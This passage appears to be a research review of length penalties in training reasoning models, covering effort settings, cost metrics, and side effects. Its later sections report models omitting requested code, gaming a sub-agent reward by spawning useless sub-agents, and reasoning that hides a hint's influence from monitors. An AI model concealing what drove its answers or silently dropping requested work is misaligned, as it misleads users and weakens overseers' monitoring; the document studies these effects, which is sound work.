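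The token count n includes the model's reasoning, messages and tool calls, but not tool output or the number of turns. Making several calls at once therefore brought almost no extra reward. By the end, the model did so only 1.71% of the time, less often than in the second round. The token penalty had left room for fewer steps. Further training on rollouts with several calls per turn cut the average by almost a third, from 53.5 to 36.6, but lowered the solve rate by about two points, to 59.6%. Cursor counted turns and saw more parallel calls, which fits the same explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways for a proper comparison.

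### When time and tokens pull apart

An agent can also hand parts of a task to copies of itself or to other models, called sub-agents, which work at the same time. This often saves time and uses more tokens. Kimi Team, whose Toggle method alternates between limited and unlimited budgets, trained Kimi K2.5 to coordinate sub-agents and measured cost in "critical steps". The work proceeds in stages, and in each stage only the slowest sub-agent counts:

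critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

The measure is adapted from project planning, where the longest chain of dependent tasks determines when the project finishes. Suppose a search takes 40 steps and the main agent needs one step to divide it up.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 40 | 40 |
| Four sub-agents, 10 steps each | 41 | 11 |
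| Four sub-agents, with 25, 5, 5 and 5 steps | 41 | 26 |
| Eight sub-agents, 10 steps each, half of them repeating the others' work | 81 | 11 |

A penalty on total steps would slightly favour the single agent, although that agent takes almost four times as long as four equal sub-agents. A penalty on critical steps favours an even division of work, but it is the same for four sub-agents and eight, even though using eight doubles the work. Someone waiting for the answer would prefer the penalty on critical steps, while someone paying by the token would prefer the one on total steps.

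Training also tended to settle on a single agent doing all the work, so the team added a reward for creating sub-agents. The model then created many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. To prevent this, the team added a second reward for sub-agents that completed their assignments, although a sub-agent could presumably complete an assignment that duplicated another's. The team gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training.

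On searches that require collecting many items, the sub-agents cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. The score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results are good evidence that the sub-agents save time, but they don't show whether they save tokens.

### Training for a chosen level of effort

No single penalty weight suits every user. Someone fixing a typo wants a quick answer, while someone tracing a fault through a large codebase may be happy to let the agent work for an hour. Many models therefore let the user choose an effort level, and some developers train for this by varying the penalty with the level.

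Beam receives the requested effort as a number, and a higher number gives the rollout a larger budget. A rollout that exhausts its budget stops and earns no correctness reward. A linear length penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. Elsewhere in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection says the penalty applies only to tokens beyond the budget for each effort level. Both descriptions can be true only if the penalty starts at a lower token count than the one that stops the rollout.

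The length penalty also applies to failed rollouts. When a judge model finds that a rollout passed the tests by cheating, the rollout loses its correctness reward but keeps its length penalty, so it gets the same reward as an honest failure of the same length. In smaller experiments, penalizing failures for length led to collapse. Reflection reports no such collapse, and the median response length varied by at most a third for each mixture of training tasks. One likely reason is that the developers removed tasks the model nearly always failed, where this kind of penalty does the most harm.

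Reflection tested effort settings from 64 to 512 on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks. The final model's score rose with effort all the way to the highest setting. It reached 41% there, up from 35% about four fifths of the way through training. Reflection plots the results at lower settings but doesn't give the exact scores. On a revised version of the benchmark, Beam scored 43.3% at effort 512, far below the 68.0% scored by Kimi K3, a larger open model.

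After reinforcement learning, the model solved more tasks at a similar length and needed fewer tokens to match a given score. Reflection attributes this efficiency to the length penalty. But the training also taught the model to solve the tasks, and a more capable model may need fewer attempts regardless of the reward. A training run without the length penalty would separate the two effects.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a similar design for a coding agent trained from Kimi K3:

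reward = success − λ × cost

Cognition sets a different coefficient λ (lambda) for each effort level, using the slope of the original model's curve of performance against cost. If an extra dollar raises the success rate by 5 percentage points at medium effort but only 1 at maximum effort, the coefficients would be 0.05 and 0.01 per dollar. At those values, the original model would gain nothing by spending slightly more or less, so training should improve results at each level without making the levels more alike.

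On FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, SWE-2 averaged 53 steps at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at maximum. At medium effort it scored higher than the company's previous model, SWE-1.7, which averaged 127 steps, and it cost 81% less. Much of that gain may come from its stronger starting model, Kimi K3, which scored 44.2% on the benchmark, compared with 50.0% for SWE-2. According to Cognition, Kimi K3's developers trained a separate expert for each combination of subject and effort level, then combined the experts into one model.

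OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offer effort settings. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, as having five or six settings each. The Ultra setting works at about the same effort as Max but uses four sub-agents to finish sooner, so it doesn't necessarily reason better. Kimi Team compared Kimi K2.5 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro at its "high" thinking level. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 compares results by effort level, according to *what frontiercode actually tells*.

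Anthropic's models have also accepted a limit on thinking tokens, which works differently from an effort level. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn when the limit was 32,000, and 387 when it was 4,000. The lower limit barely reduced the median because the model rarely came near either limit.

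These settings and scores show what a user can choose and what the choice achieves, but not how a company trained the model to respond to each setting. A "high" setting could come from a smaller length penalty, a larger budget, a separate expert or examples of longer reasoning. The names are also not comparable between companies. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which tests settings from "none" to "max", treats each name as specific to its model.

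## Measuring whether shorter means more efficient

Most of the results so far give a model's average accuracy and average number of tokens, but both averages can mislead. A model can often write less on easy questions without making more mistakes, and those savings can hide losses on hard questions. The table gives made-up results for a model on 80 easy and 20 hard questions, before and after training with a length penalty.

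| Questions | Tokens per attempt | Accuracy | Tokens per solved question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before | 2,000 | 95% | 2,105 |
| Easy, after | 800 | 95% | 842 |
| Hard, before | 20,000 | 60% | 33,333 |
| Hard, after | 12,000 | 30% | 40,000 |
| All, before | 5,600 | 88% | 6,364 |
| All, after | 3,040 | 82% | 3,707 |

Over the whole test, the model writes 46% less and loses six points of accuracy, a trade many developers would accept. But on hard questions, it writes 40% less per attempt and solves only half as many as before, so it uses 20% more tokens for each one it solves.

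### Tokens per solved task

Tokens per solved task is the total number of tokens a model wrote, including those in failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks it solved. This number rises whenever the success rate falls by a larger proportion than the average length of an attempt. If a program can check each answer and every attempt has the same chance of success, it is also the average number of tokens the model would write if it retried until an attempt worked.

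Failures cost more when a person has to check each attempt. Suppose reviewing an attempt costs as much as generating 10,000 tokens. With review included, the cost per solved hard question in the example rises from the equivalent of 50,000 tokens to about 73,000, an increase of 47% rather than the 20% without review.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) reports the inverse of this quantity, correct answers per 1,000 output tokens. It divides total correct answers by total tokens across the whole test, because averaging the ratio question by question gives too much weight to short, lucky answers. Suppose one model gets one question right in 100 tokens and another wrong in 10,000, while a second model gets both right in 1,000 tokens each. Averaging question by question gives the first model a score of 5 and the second a score of 1. Dividing the totals lowers the first model's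 score to about 0.1 and leaves the second's at 1.

They then split the measure into parts that show where a model loses efficiency:

tokens per solved task = average tokens / (share of attempts that finish × share of finished attempts that are right)

One of the tests, CogniLoad, consists of puzzles in which a model tracks changing facts about several people. The accuracy of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, was 76% and 75%, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini averaged 14,416. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the token limit first. Many of the other inefficient models finished their answers but got more of them wrong.

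The share of answers that finish within the test's length limit matters when judging a length penalty, because a model can gain accuracy just by finishing more of its answers before they are cut off. This probably happened in the tests of the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP).

Tokens per solved task has the same weakness as accuracy divided by length, since a model can do well on it while getting most answers wrong. Developers therefore need to report accuracy next to it, and to report both separately for easy and hard tasks.

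### Accuracy at several token budgets

A single average also doesn't show how a model performs at different token budgets. A penalised model might score 70% with 2,000 tokens and 75% with 16,000, while the original scores 50% and 85%. The penalised model would then suit someone who needs a quick answer, but the original would be better for a hard problem that needs more tokens. Tests should include budgets well beyond the limit used in training, or they will miss the length-overfitting that Kimi Team described.

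*LLM Complexity* (2026) measures accuracy at several budgets by generating a single chain of thought of up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers cut it at various points from 1,000 tokens upwards and ask the model to answer from what it has written. Because every budget uses the same chain of thought, chance differences between attempts do not affect the comparison. If the model stops early, they prompt it to continue, so the method measures how accurate the model could be with more tokens, not how many it would use without prompting.

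In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used similar cuts to find out whether a setting that shortens reasoning gets a model to the answer in fewer tokens or just makes it stop sooner. They tested OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from the multi-subject MMLU-Pro. For each question, they cut a high-effort run to the length of a finished low- or medium-effort run and compared the two.

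The finished lower-effort run was more accurate than the high-effort run in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. This comparison favours lower effort, because the lower-effort run had stopped on its own while the high-effort run was usually unfinished. The researchers therefore also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by which runs had finished.

| Pairs of runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to the lower-effort run's lead |
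|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still reasoning | +3.4 to +15.8 points |
| Both still reasoning | −1.0 to +3.2 points |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 points |

Most of lower effort's lead came from finishing first. Where both runs were still going, the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy, so there is little sign that lower effort made the first 512 tokens more useful. High effort could also be more accurate when allowed to finish.

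A prompt can shorten reasoning without making it much more efficient. Telling Qwen3-14B its token limit and asking it to be concise made its typical reasoning 12% to 17% shorter, but hardly changed its accuracy when the reasoning was cut off at the same point. The size of the stated limit had little effect on length. Raising it from 512 tokens to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

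A different instruction, to reason concisely and give a usable answer early, worked better. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. It rose by 2.7 points even among pairs where neither run had finished, so this instruction improved the early reasoning. The gain at 2,048 tokens was too small to be sure it was real.

Carlon and colleagues also measured how much probability a model gave to the right option. That probability was below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the high-effort runs cut at the same length. When lower effort led to a wrong answer, the model was often almost certain of it. Accuracy doesn't measure this overconfidence, which matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

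They recommend reporting four results separately: how often a model finishes correctly before a deadline, how accurate its answer is when it is stopped, how unfinished runs compare with each other, and how much probability the model assigns to the right answer. Results for unfinished runs are harder to interpret at high token budgets, because the questions that remain are mostly hard. At 8,192 tokens, only 19% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond were unfinished.

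The experiments covered prompts and effort settings, but the method would also work for length penalties. If a penalised model does better than the original at 2,000 tokens only because it has finished by then, a developer might get much of the same benefit by cutting off the original model at that point and asking for its answer.

### A saving that looked free on familiar questions

Tests that resemble the training data can miss the damage altogether. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among listed options and give a probability for each. Their AutoThink models answer at once if one option has a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise reason for up to 4,096 tokens. The reward in reinforcement learning is how much the probabilities improve after reasoning, minus 0.0001 for each token over a budget.

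They tried several budgets on a 4-billion-parameter model and evaluated the results on two tests. The first has 2,986 new questions of the same kinds as the training questions. The second, DecisionPivot, has pairs of cases that differ in one detail that changes the answer, and the model must get both right. The columns for tokens and finished reasoning refer to the first test.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar kinds of question | Average tokens | Reasoning that finished | DecisionPivot pairs right |
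|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 1,140 | 89.5% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 74.6% | 511 | 99.7% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 74.3% | 677 | 99.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 74.8% | 722 | 99.3% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 74.5% | 1,186 | 91.6% | 61.7% |

Under the tightest budget, the model used less than half the tokens on the familiar questions with no loss of accuracy. But its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on DecisionPivot, where more of the questions need step-by-step calculation.

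Training without the penalty gave the best DecisionPivot score, but about a third of the reasoning there hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with about a tenth under the 3,072-token budget. The software closes unfinished reasoning and reads an answer from it, so these cases could still count as correct. They would count as failures in a system that waits for the model to finish. The lead over the 3,072-token budget is only 1.8 points, not much more than the uncertainty of about ±1.3 points that Zhuang and colleagues give for a similar comparison.

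They then grouped the DecisionPivot questions by how many tokens the model had used to reason about them before reinforcement learning. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095. The larger budget reduced that loss to 4.2 points.

The 9-billion-parameter model had a different problem, finishing its reasoning on only 46% of the familiar questions before reinforcement learning. After training with a budget of 3,072 tokens, it finished on 94%, its average length fell from 2,494 tokens to 868, and its DecisionPivot score rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. The gain came from questions it had previously failed to finish, where accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Some of that gain may be chance, since a second attempt at a question that went badly will often go better. Zhuang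 and colleagues report no run of this model without a penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

### The length at which accuracy peaks

Comparing a few budgets shows whether one setting beats another, but to find the best length, researchers have to train many models that differ only in how strongly training limits length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* does this with three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model with each of three methods at several strengths: Arora and Zanette's formula, ALP, and DRPO, which gives shorter correct answers more weight. They used only ALP for the other two models, and also trained all three without a penalty. They then plotted accuracy against average length on four mathematics tests and, for one model, on two programming tests.

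In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best model with ALP scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens, while the model without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. The pattern remained when the researchers retested the smallest model with a limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so cut-off answers do not explain it.

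There were exceptions. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics test, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. On the other mathematics tests, Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a penalty as with the best penalty, or slightly better. The best length therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

The researchers sampled 16 or 64 answers to each problem and recorded which answer was most common. The most common answer was right on more problems as length increased, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped improving. A made-up case with two problems and ten answers to each shows how this can happen.

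| Model | Right answers, problem A | Right answers, problem B | Accuracy of individual answers | Problems where the most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10, with the other 6 agreeing on a wrong answer | 70% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 65% | 2 of 2 |

Longer reasoning makes the right answer the most common one on problem B, but it also turns some right answers to problem A into various wrong ones. In the experiments, too, the most common answer was right more often at long lengths, but a larger share of answers differed from it. These two effects account for the peak in accuracy, but they don't explain why answers vary more with longer reasoning.

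The best length also depends on how people use the model. A medium length may be best for someone who takes a single answer, while longer reasoning may help someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one. But every sample adds to the total, so 16 answers of 12,000 tokens each use 192,000 tokens per question.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and its longer-reasoning variant

Most of these experiments use small models, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a comparison for a much larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty and an experimental variant, Speciale, with a reduced one. The table gives scores, with average output tokens in brackets. The last three columns are calculated from those figures and are approximate, because DeepSeek rounds token counts to the nearest thousand.

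| Test | V3.2 | Speciale | Tokens per right answer, V3.2 | Tokens per right answer, Speciale | Extra tokens per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) | 17,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 34,000 | 53,000 | 290,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% (16,000) | 88.7% (27,000) | 19,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
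| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 8,500 | 19,000 | 270,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 84,000 | 114,000 | 250,000 |

V3.2 uses fewer tokens per right answer on every test, but Speciale answers more questions correctly. The last column shows how many extra tokens Speciale uses for each additional right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Speciale writes 14,000 more tokens per question and answers 5.5 more questions per hundred correctly, so each additional right answer takes about 250,000 tokens, three times V3.2's average per right answer. Using that many tokens would be wasteful for routine questions but might be worthwhile for a problem that can't be solved with fewer.

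The figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty. Speciale trained only on reasoning tasks, whereas V3.2 also trained on agent tasks and on being helpful to users. DeepSeek also gave Speciale extra data and a different reward method for mathematical proofs. Any of these changes could have raised its mathematics scores. Its gain of 2.9 points on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one question.

A model can also score higher without reasoning longer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with 15,000 tokens, beating Speciale with fewer than half as many tokens.

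V3.2 also shows why developers should measure length on tasks outside the training set. Its training included a length penalty for agent tasks, but on tests with tools not used in training, the model often checked its work repeatedly, and its attempts ran past the 128,000-token limit. DeepSeek found that this lowered the model's scores.

### Cost per task on current models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes the average cost, time and output tokens per task for each model it runs on its Intelligence Index. These averages include unsolved tasks, so a model that fails quickly looks efficient. The version of the index that the firm introduced in October gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

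Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports on the highest-scoring model in November 2026. At its maximum setting, Anthropic's model scored 65, and tasks averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes each. It wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, nearly four times the median for comparable models. It also read 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred times as many, so counting only output tokens misses most of the text it processed.

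Cost also depends on prices, and the cost per task can rise even when a price falls. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. Fable 5.1 also scored four points higher.

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from Sol's listed price per token, which is a fifth of Astra's and would have cut the cost to roughly 20% even if token use had stayed the same.

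Despite the equal overall scores, Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on one coding test because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Artificial Analysis tested the models from outside, and its figures do not show whether a length penalty contributed to the omissions.

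## Side effects of training for brevity

To find out whether a length penalty causes omissions, researchers have to train the same model with and without one, then test both versions on other tasks. In early 2026, two researchers at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. They trained the models on 2,400 mathematics problems from the same dataset, using Arora and Zanette's correct-only formula, mostly with the coefficient α at 0.4 or below. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Arora and Zanette had trained.

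The runs were stable, and the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote only about 15% as much as the original. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same, but the researchers sampled only one answer to each problem at each stage, so they could have missed a drop of ten points. The penalty applied only to correct answers, so wrong answers gained nothing from being short, and any carelessness had to come from the pressure to prefer shorter correct answers.

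### Quicker methods and missing code

One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one mistake, "independant". The original Qwen3-4B got this right 94% of the time, by reciting the text and checking each word. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, the model considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that it contained no mistakes.

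The model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so training had changed how it approached the task as well as how much it wrote. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

Even a long correct answer would receive a far higher reward than a wrong count, so the reward formula gives the model no reason to skim a text like this one. More likely, the model learned to favor quick methods on mathematics problems, where they often work, and then did the same when proofreading.

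The evidence for this drop is moderate. With 100 attempts per model, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and it comes from one text with one mistake. The baseline is also the model before any reinforcement learning, so the mathematics training itself may have caused part of the change.

Arora and Zanette provide a better-controlled example of habits carrying over from training to other tasks. They trained models only on mathematics but also tested them on Logical Deduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 45% of the puzzles before training, 39% after training without a penalty and 24% after training with a penalty (α = 0.4). The 7-billion-parameter model solved 83%, 82% and 78%, respectively. On CommonSenseQA, which needs less working, the larger model wrote 43% less at the same α, and its accuracy fell by less than two points.

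In the MATS researchers' other detailed example, a programming task, the model received the code for a class (a group of related functions called methods). It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any method that used it, and return the complete code. The researchers compared the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained without a penalty, and their most compressed version, with 50 attempts at each task.

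On two of the tasks, the compressed model succeeded much less often. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out all the remaining methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's success rate recovered fully.

The researchers conclude that the model still essentially completed the task, since it omitted only text it would have copied unchanged. This is generous, because the request was for the complete code. A programmer can paste the new function into an existing file without losing anything, but if a tool replaces the file with the model's output, the omitted methods are deleted and the program may break.

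The training may explain why the model left out this text. A mathematics checker evaluates only the final result, while the penalty counted the tokens in both the reasoning and the answer. Copying something unchanged therefore increased the penalty without earning any reward.

Shortening a response is sensible if the user still gets what they asked for. For example, Arora and Zanette's larger model, with α at 0.4, cut more than a page of reasoning about 1 + 1 to three sentences and gave the same answer. The spelling count fails this test because the number was wrong. The code would have been a good answer to a request for just the changed parts, so it fails only because of what the user requested.

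A language model that read the reasoning could not tell which responses were missing methods, so a developer would have to check the code itself.

### Refusals and ordinary chat

The researchers also gave three models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. A judge model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals with explanations, and hard refusals, which were short and strict.

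In all three models, hard refusals were more common with a length penalty of 0.4 than with no penalty, by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in the DeepSeek model and 3 in Nemotron. The Nemotron difference is the least certain. Soft refusals became less common. The researchers had expected full compliance to rise along with hard refusals, since it also avoids a long explanation, but compliance changed only slightly and in no consistent direction.

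The penalty therefore seems to have changed how the models refused more than how often. A short refusal is enough for an obviously fraudulent request, but someone whose legitimate request looks suspicious would lose the explanation that might have helped them rephrase it.

For ordinary chat, the researchers used 100 real user requests from the WildBench collection to compare Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. The judge saw only the final answers and checked them for confident false statements, confusion, a hostile or crude tone, and too much or too little information. The results were very similar for both models. This makes a large change in ordinary conversation unlikely, but 100 requests are too few to detect a small one. If a problem rose from 5% of answers to 10%, the difference could easily be mistaken for chance.

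### Why two studies disagreed about faithfulness

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it states what led to the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they often test it with hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should give the hint as a reason.

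According to the MATS researchers, Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and found that faithfulness fell with a length penalty. The MATS researchers instead had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the hint as a reason for the answer and found that faithfulness rose.

The two methods differ when the model mentions the hint but claims to set it aside, for example by noting the professor's opinion and then promising to work independently. A search for mentions counts this as faithful, but the stricter judge does not, because the model then switched to the professor's answer. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the same set of answers can produce both findings.

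| Reasoning in 100 answers that switched to the hint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 10 | 20 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to set it aside | 50 | 20 |
| Does not mention the hint | 40 | 60 |
| Faithfulness, counting mentions | 60% | 40% |
| Faithfulness, counting stated reliance | 10% | 20% |

Counting stated reliance is closer to the definition of faithfulness, but mentions also matter to readers of the reasoning because even a misleading one shows that there was a hint. In this example, the trained model more often discloses its reliance on the hint, but it also more often omits the hint entirely.

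The MATS researchers tested this explanation on the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. For each type of hint, stated reliance on the hint rose with the strength of the length penalty. When the researchers counted mentions of the hint instead, their results matched the earlier figures to within the margin of error for all but one model.

To reproduce those figures, the researchers first had to find the right position for the hint. Faithfulness rates were quite different when the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and its position mattered more than whether a keyword search or a language model did the scoring. The researchers put the hint in the middle for most of their tests because earlier studies usually did and models switched most often with it there. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the hints were in the same position.

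### Whether shorter answers explain the rise

In the main test, on 5,000 questions from the multi-subject MMLU benchmark, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. Across models, the rise was roughly proportional to how much training had shortened their answers on MATH-500.

This result is surprising because the training problems contained no hints and the reward did not depend on reporting them. Perhaps the original model's shorter answers were already more faithful, and the penalty just made short answers more common. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that shorter reasoning tended to be more faithful.

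To check this, the MATS researchers grouped the answers by length. They then calculated how faithful the original model would have been if its answers had the same mix of lengths as the trained model's. The table illustrates the method with made-up numbers.

| Length of answer | Original model, share of answers | Original model, faithful | Trained model, share of answers | Trained model, faithful |
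|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 40% | 75% | 52% |
| Long | 75% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 25% | 100% | 49% |

With the trained model's mix of lengths, the original model would have been faithful in 35% of its answers (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20%). The change in lengths therefore accounts for 10 of the 24 points, and the other 14 come from greater faithfulness among answers of similar length. In the real data for the most strongly penalised version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the rise remained after this adjustment. The larger share of short answers can't explain the whole rise, and the calculation doesn't prove that it caused the other 41%.

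This check does not rule out another possible explanation. The faithfulness rate covers only questions on which a model switched to the hint, and training may have changed which questions those were. Suppose a model switches on 100 questions and admits relying on the hint in 30. If training makes it stop switching on 50 of the other 70, the rate rises from 30% to 60% even though the model reports hints the same way as before. Comparing only the questions on which both models switched would test this.

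The researchers also showed each model its earlier reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input, then asked it to confirm that it had *not* relied on the hint. Asking both ways corrects for a tendency to answer yes. When the earlier reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original to admit using it. This was also true when both models read the same reasoning, written by the original.

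The last comparison removes any difference in the reasoning, but the penalised model was then judging text it had not written. It may be more likely to report that hints matter without being better at identifying what had influenced it.

### Backtracking

According to the MATS researchers, Arora and Zanette found that a model trained with a length penalty went back on an earlier step an average of 6.39 times per MATH-500 answer, down from 19.14. Shorter answers alone could account for most or all of the drop, as with the word counts from LEASH training.

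The MATS researchers therefore measured how often "wait", the most common sign of backtracking, appeared per token. This rate also fell during training on mathematics. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest tended to use "wait" more often per token than the shortest, so a reward for short answers also discouraged backtracking.

The backtracking habit did not carry over simply to the MMLU questions. Among answers that switched to the hint, the overall rate of backtracking was about the same with a penalty of 0.4 as with none, but among the shorter answers, the penalised model backtracked more often per token. In the model trained without a penalty, answers with more backtracking were also more faithful than others of the same length, at least with the Stanford professor hint. Backtracking may therefore be connected to the rise in faithfulness, but the researchers did not find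 out how.

### Predicting a model's answers from its reasoning

Faithfulness can also mean that the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this kind of faithfulness in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each model on competition mathematics using truncation, the Kimi k1.5 formula, and the exact version of L1 at three token budgets, which gave 15 trained versions in total.

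In a typical test, a second model sees a patient's details and the trained model's prediction of whether the patient has diabetes. It then has to guess the trained model's prediction for a similar patient, first without and then with the reasoning about the first patient. The score is the share of possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

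If the reasoning raises the accuracy of these guesses from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The table shows three of the results, averaged over seven datasets.

| Model and training | Reduction in reasoning length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, Kimi k1.5 formula | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi k1.5 formula | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

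The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. The main reason was that the models had become less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly, and no explanation can make up for that. Across the 15 versions, changes in the gain were closely correlated with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

The worst case was diabetes prediction. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After L1 training with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still described glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. This inconsistency would matter even to someone who never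 read the reasoning, since the same patient could get different predictions on different attempts.

Consistency did not fall everywhere. On a set of bank marketing data, L1 training made Qwen3-4B more consistent, and the gain rose by about 20 points. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training, so the extra training on mathematics may have caused some of the increases and decreases.

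In another test, more like the one with hints, they added a misleading cue to 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A monitor, another language model, then read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The monitor's score combines how often it catches a real influence with how rarely it raises a false alarm. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with L1's tightest budget. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

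A separate test measured whether models adjusted their advice to suit a user's views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, and the models did not become more likely to do this.

The medical results do not show the rise that the MATS researchers found, although both studies trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and greatly shortened its output. The studies used different penalties, cues and scoring, any of which could explain the difference. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with differing results. In one, a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could perform. In the other, a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length made simple tasks harder to monitor.

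### Longer reasoning and monitoring

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations and compared models at several levels of reasoning effort. It found that a small model at high effort could perform nearly as well as a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

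This finding does not show what a length penalty does, because changing the effort setting makes the same model write more or less, whereas a penalty changes the model itself, including what it tends to leave out. A model could save 200 tokens by dropping repeated arithmetic that a monitor does not need, or by dropping its explanation of why it chose an answer.

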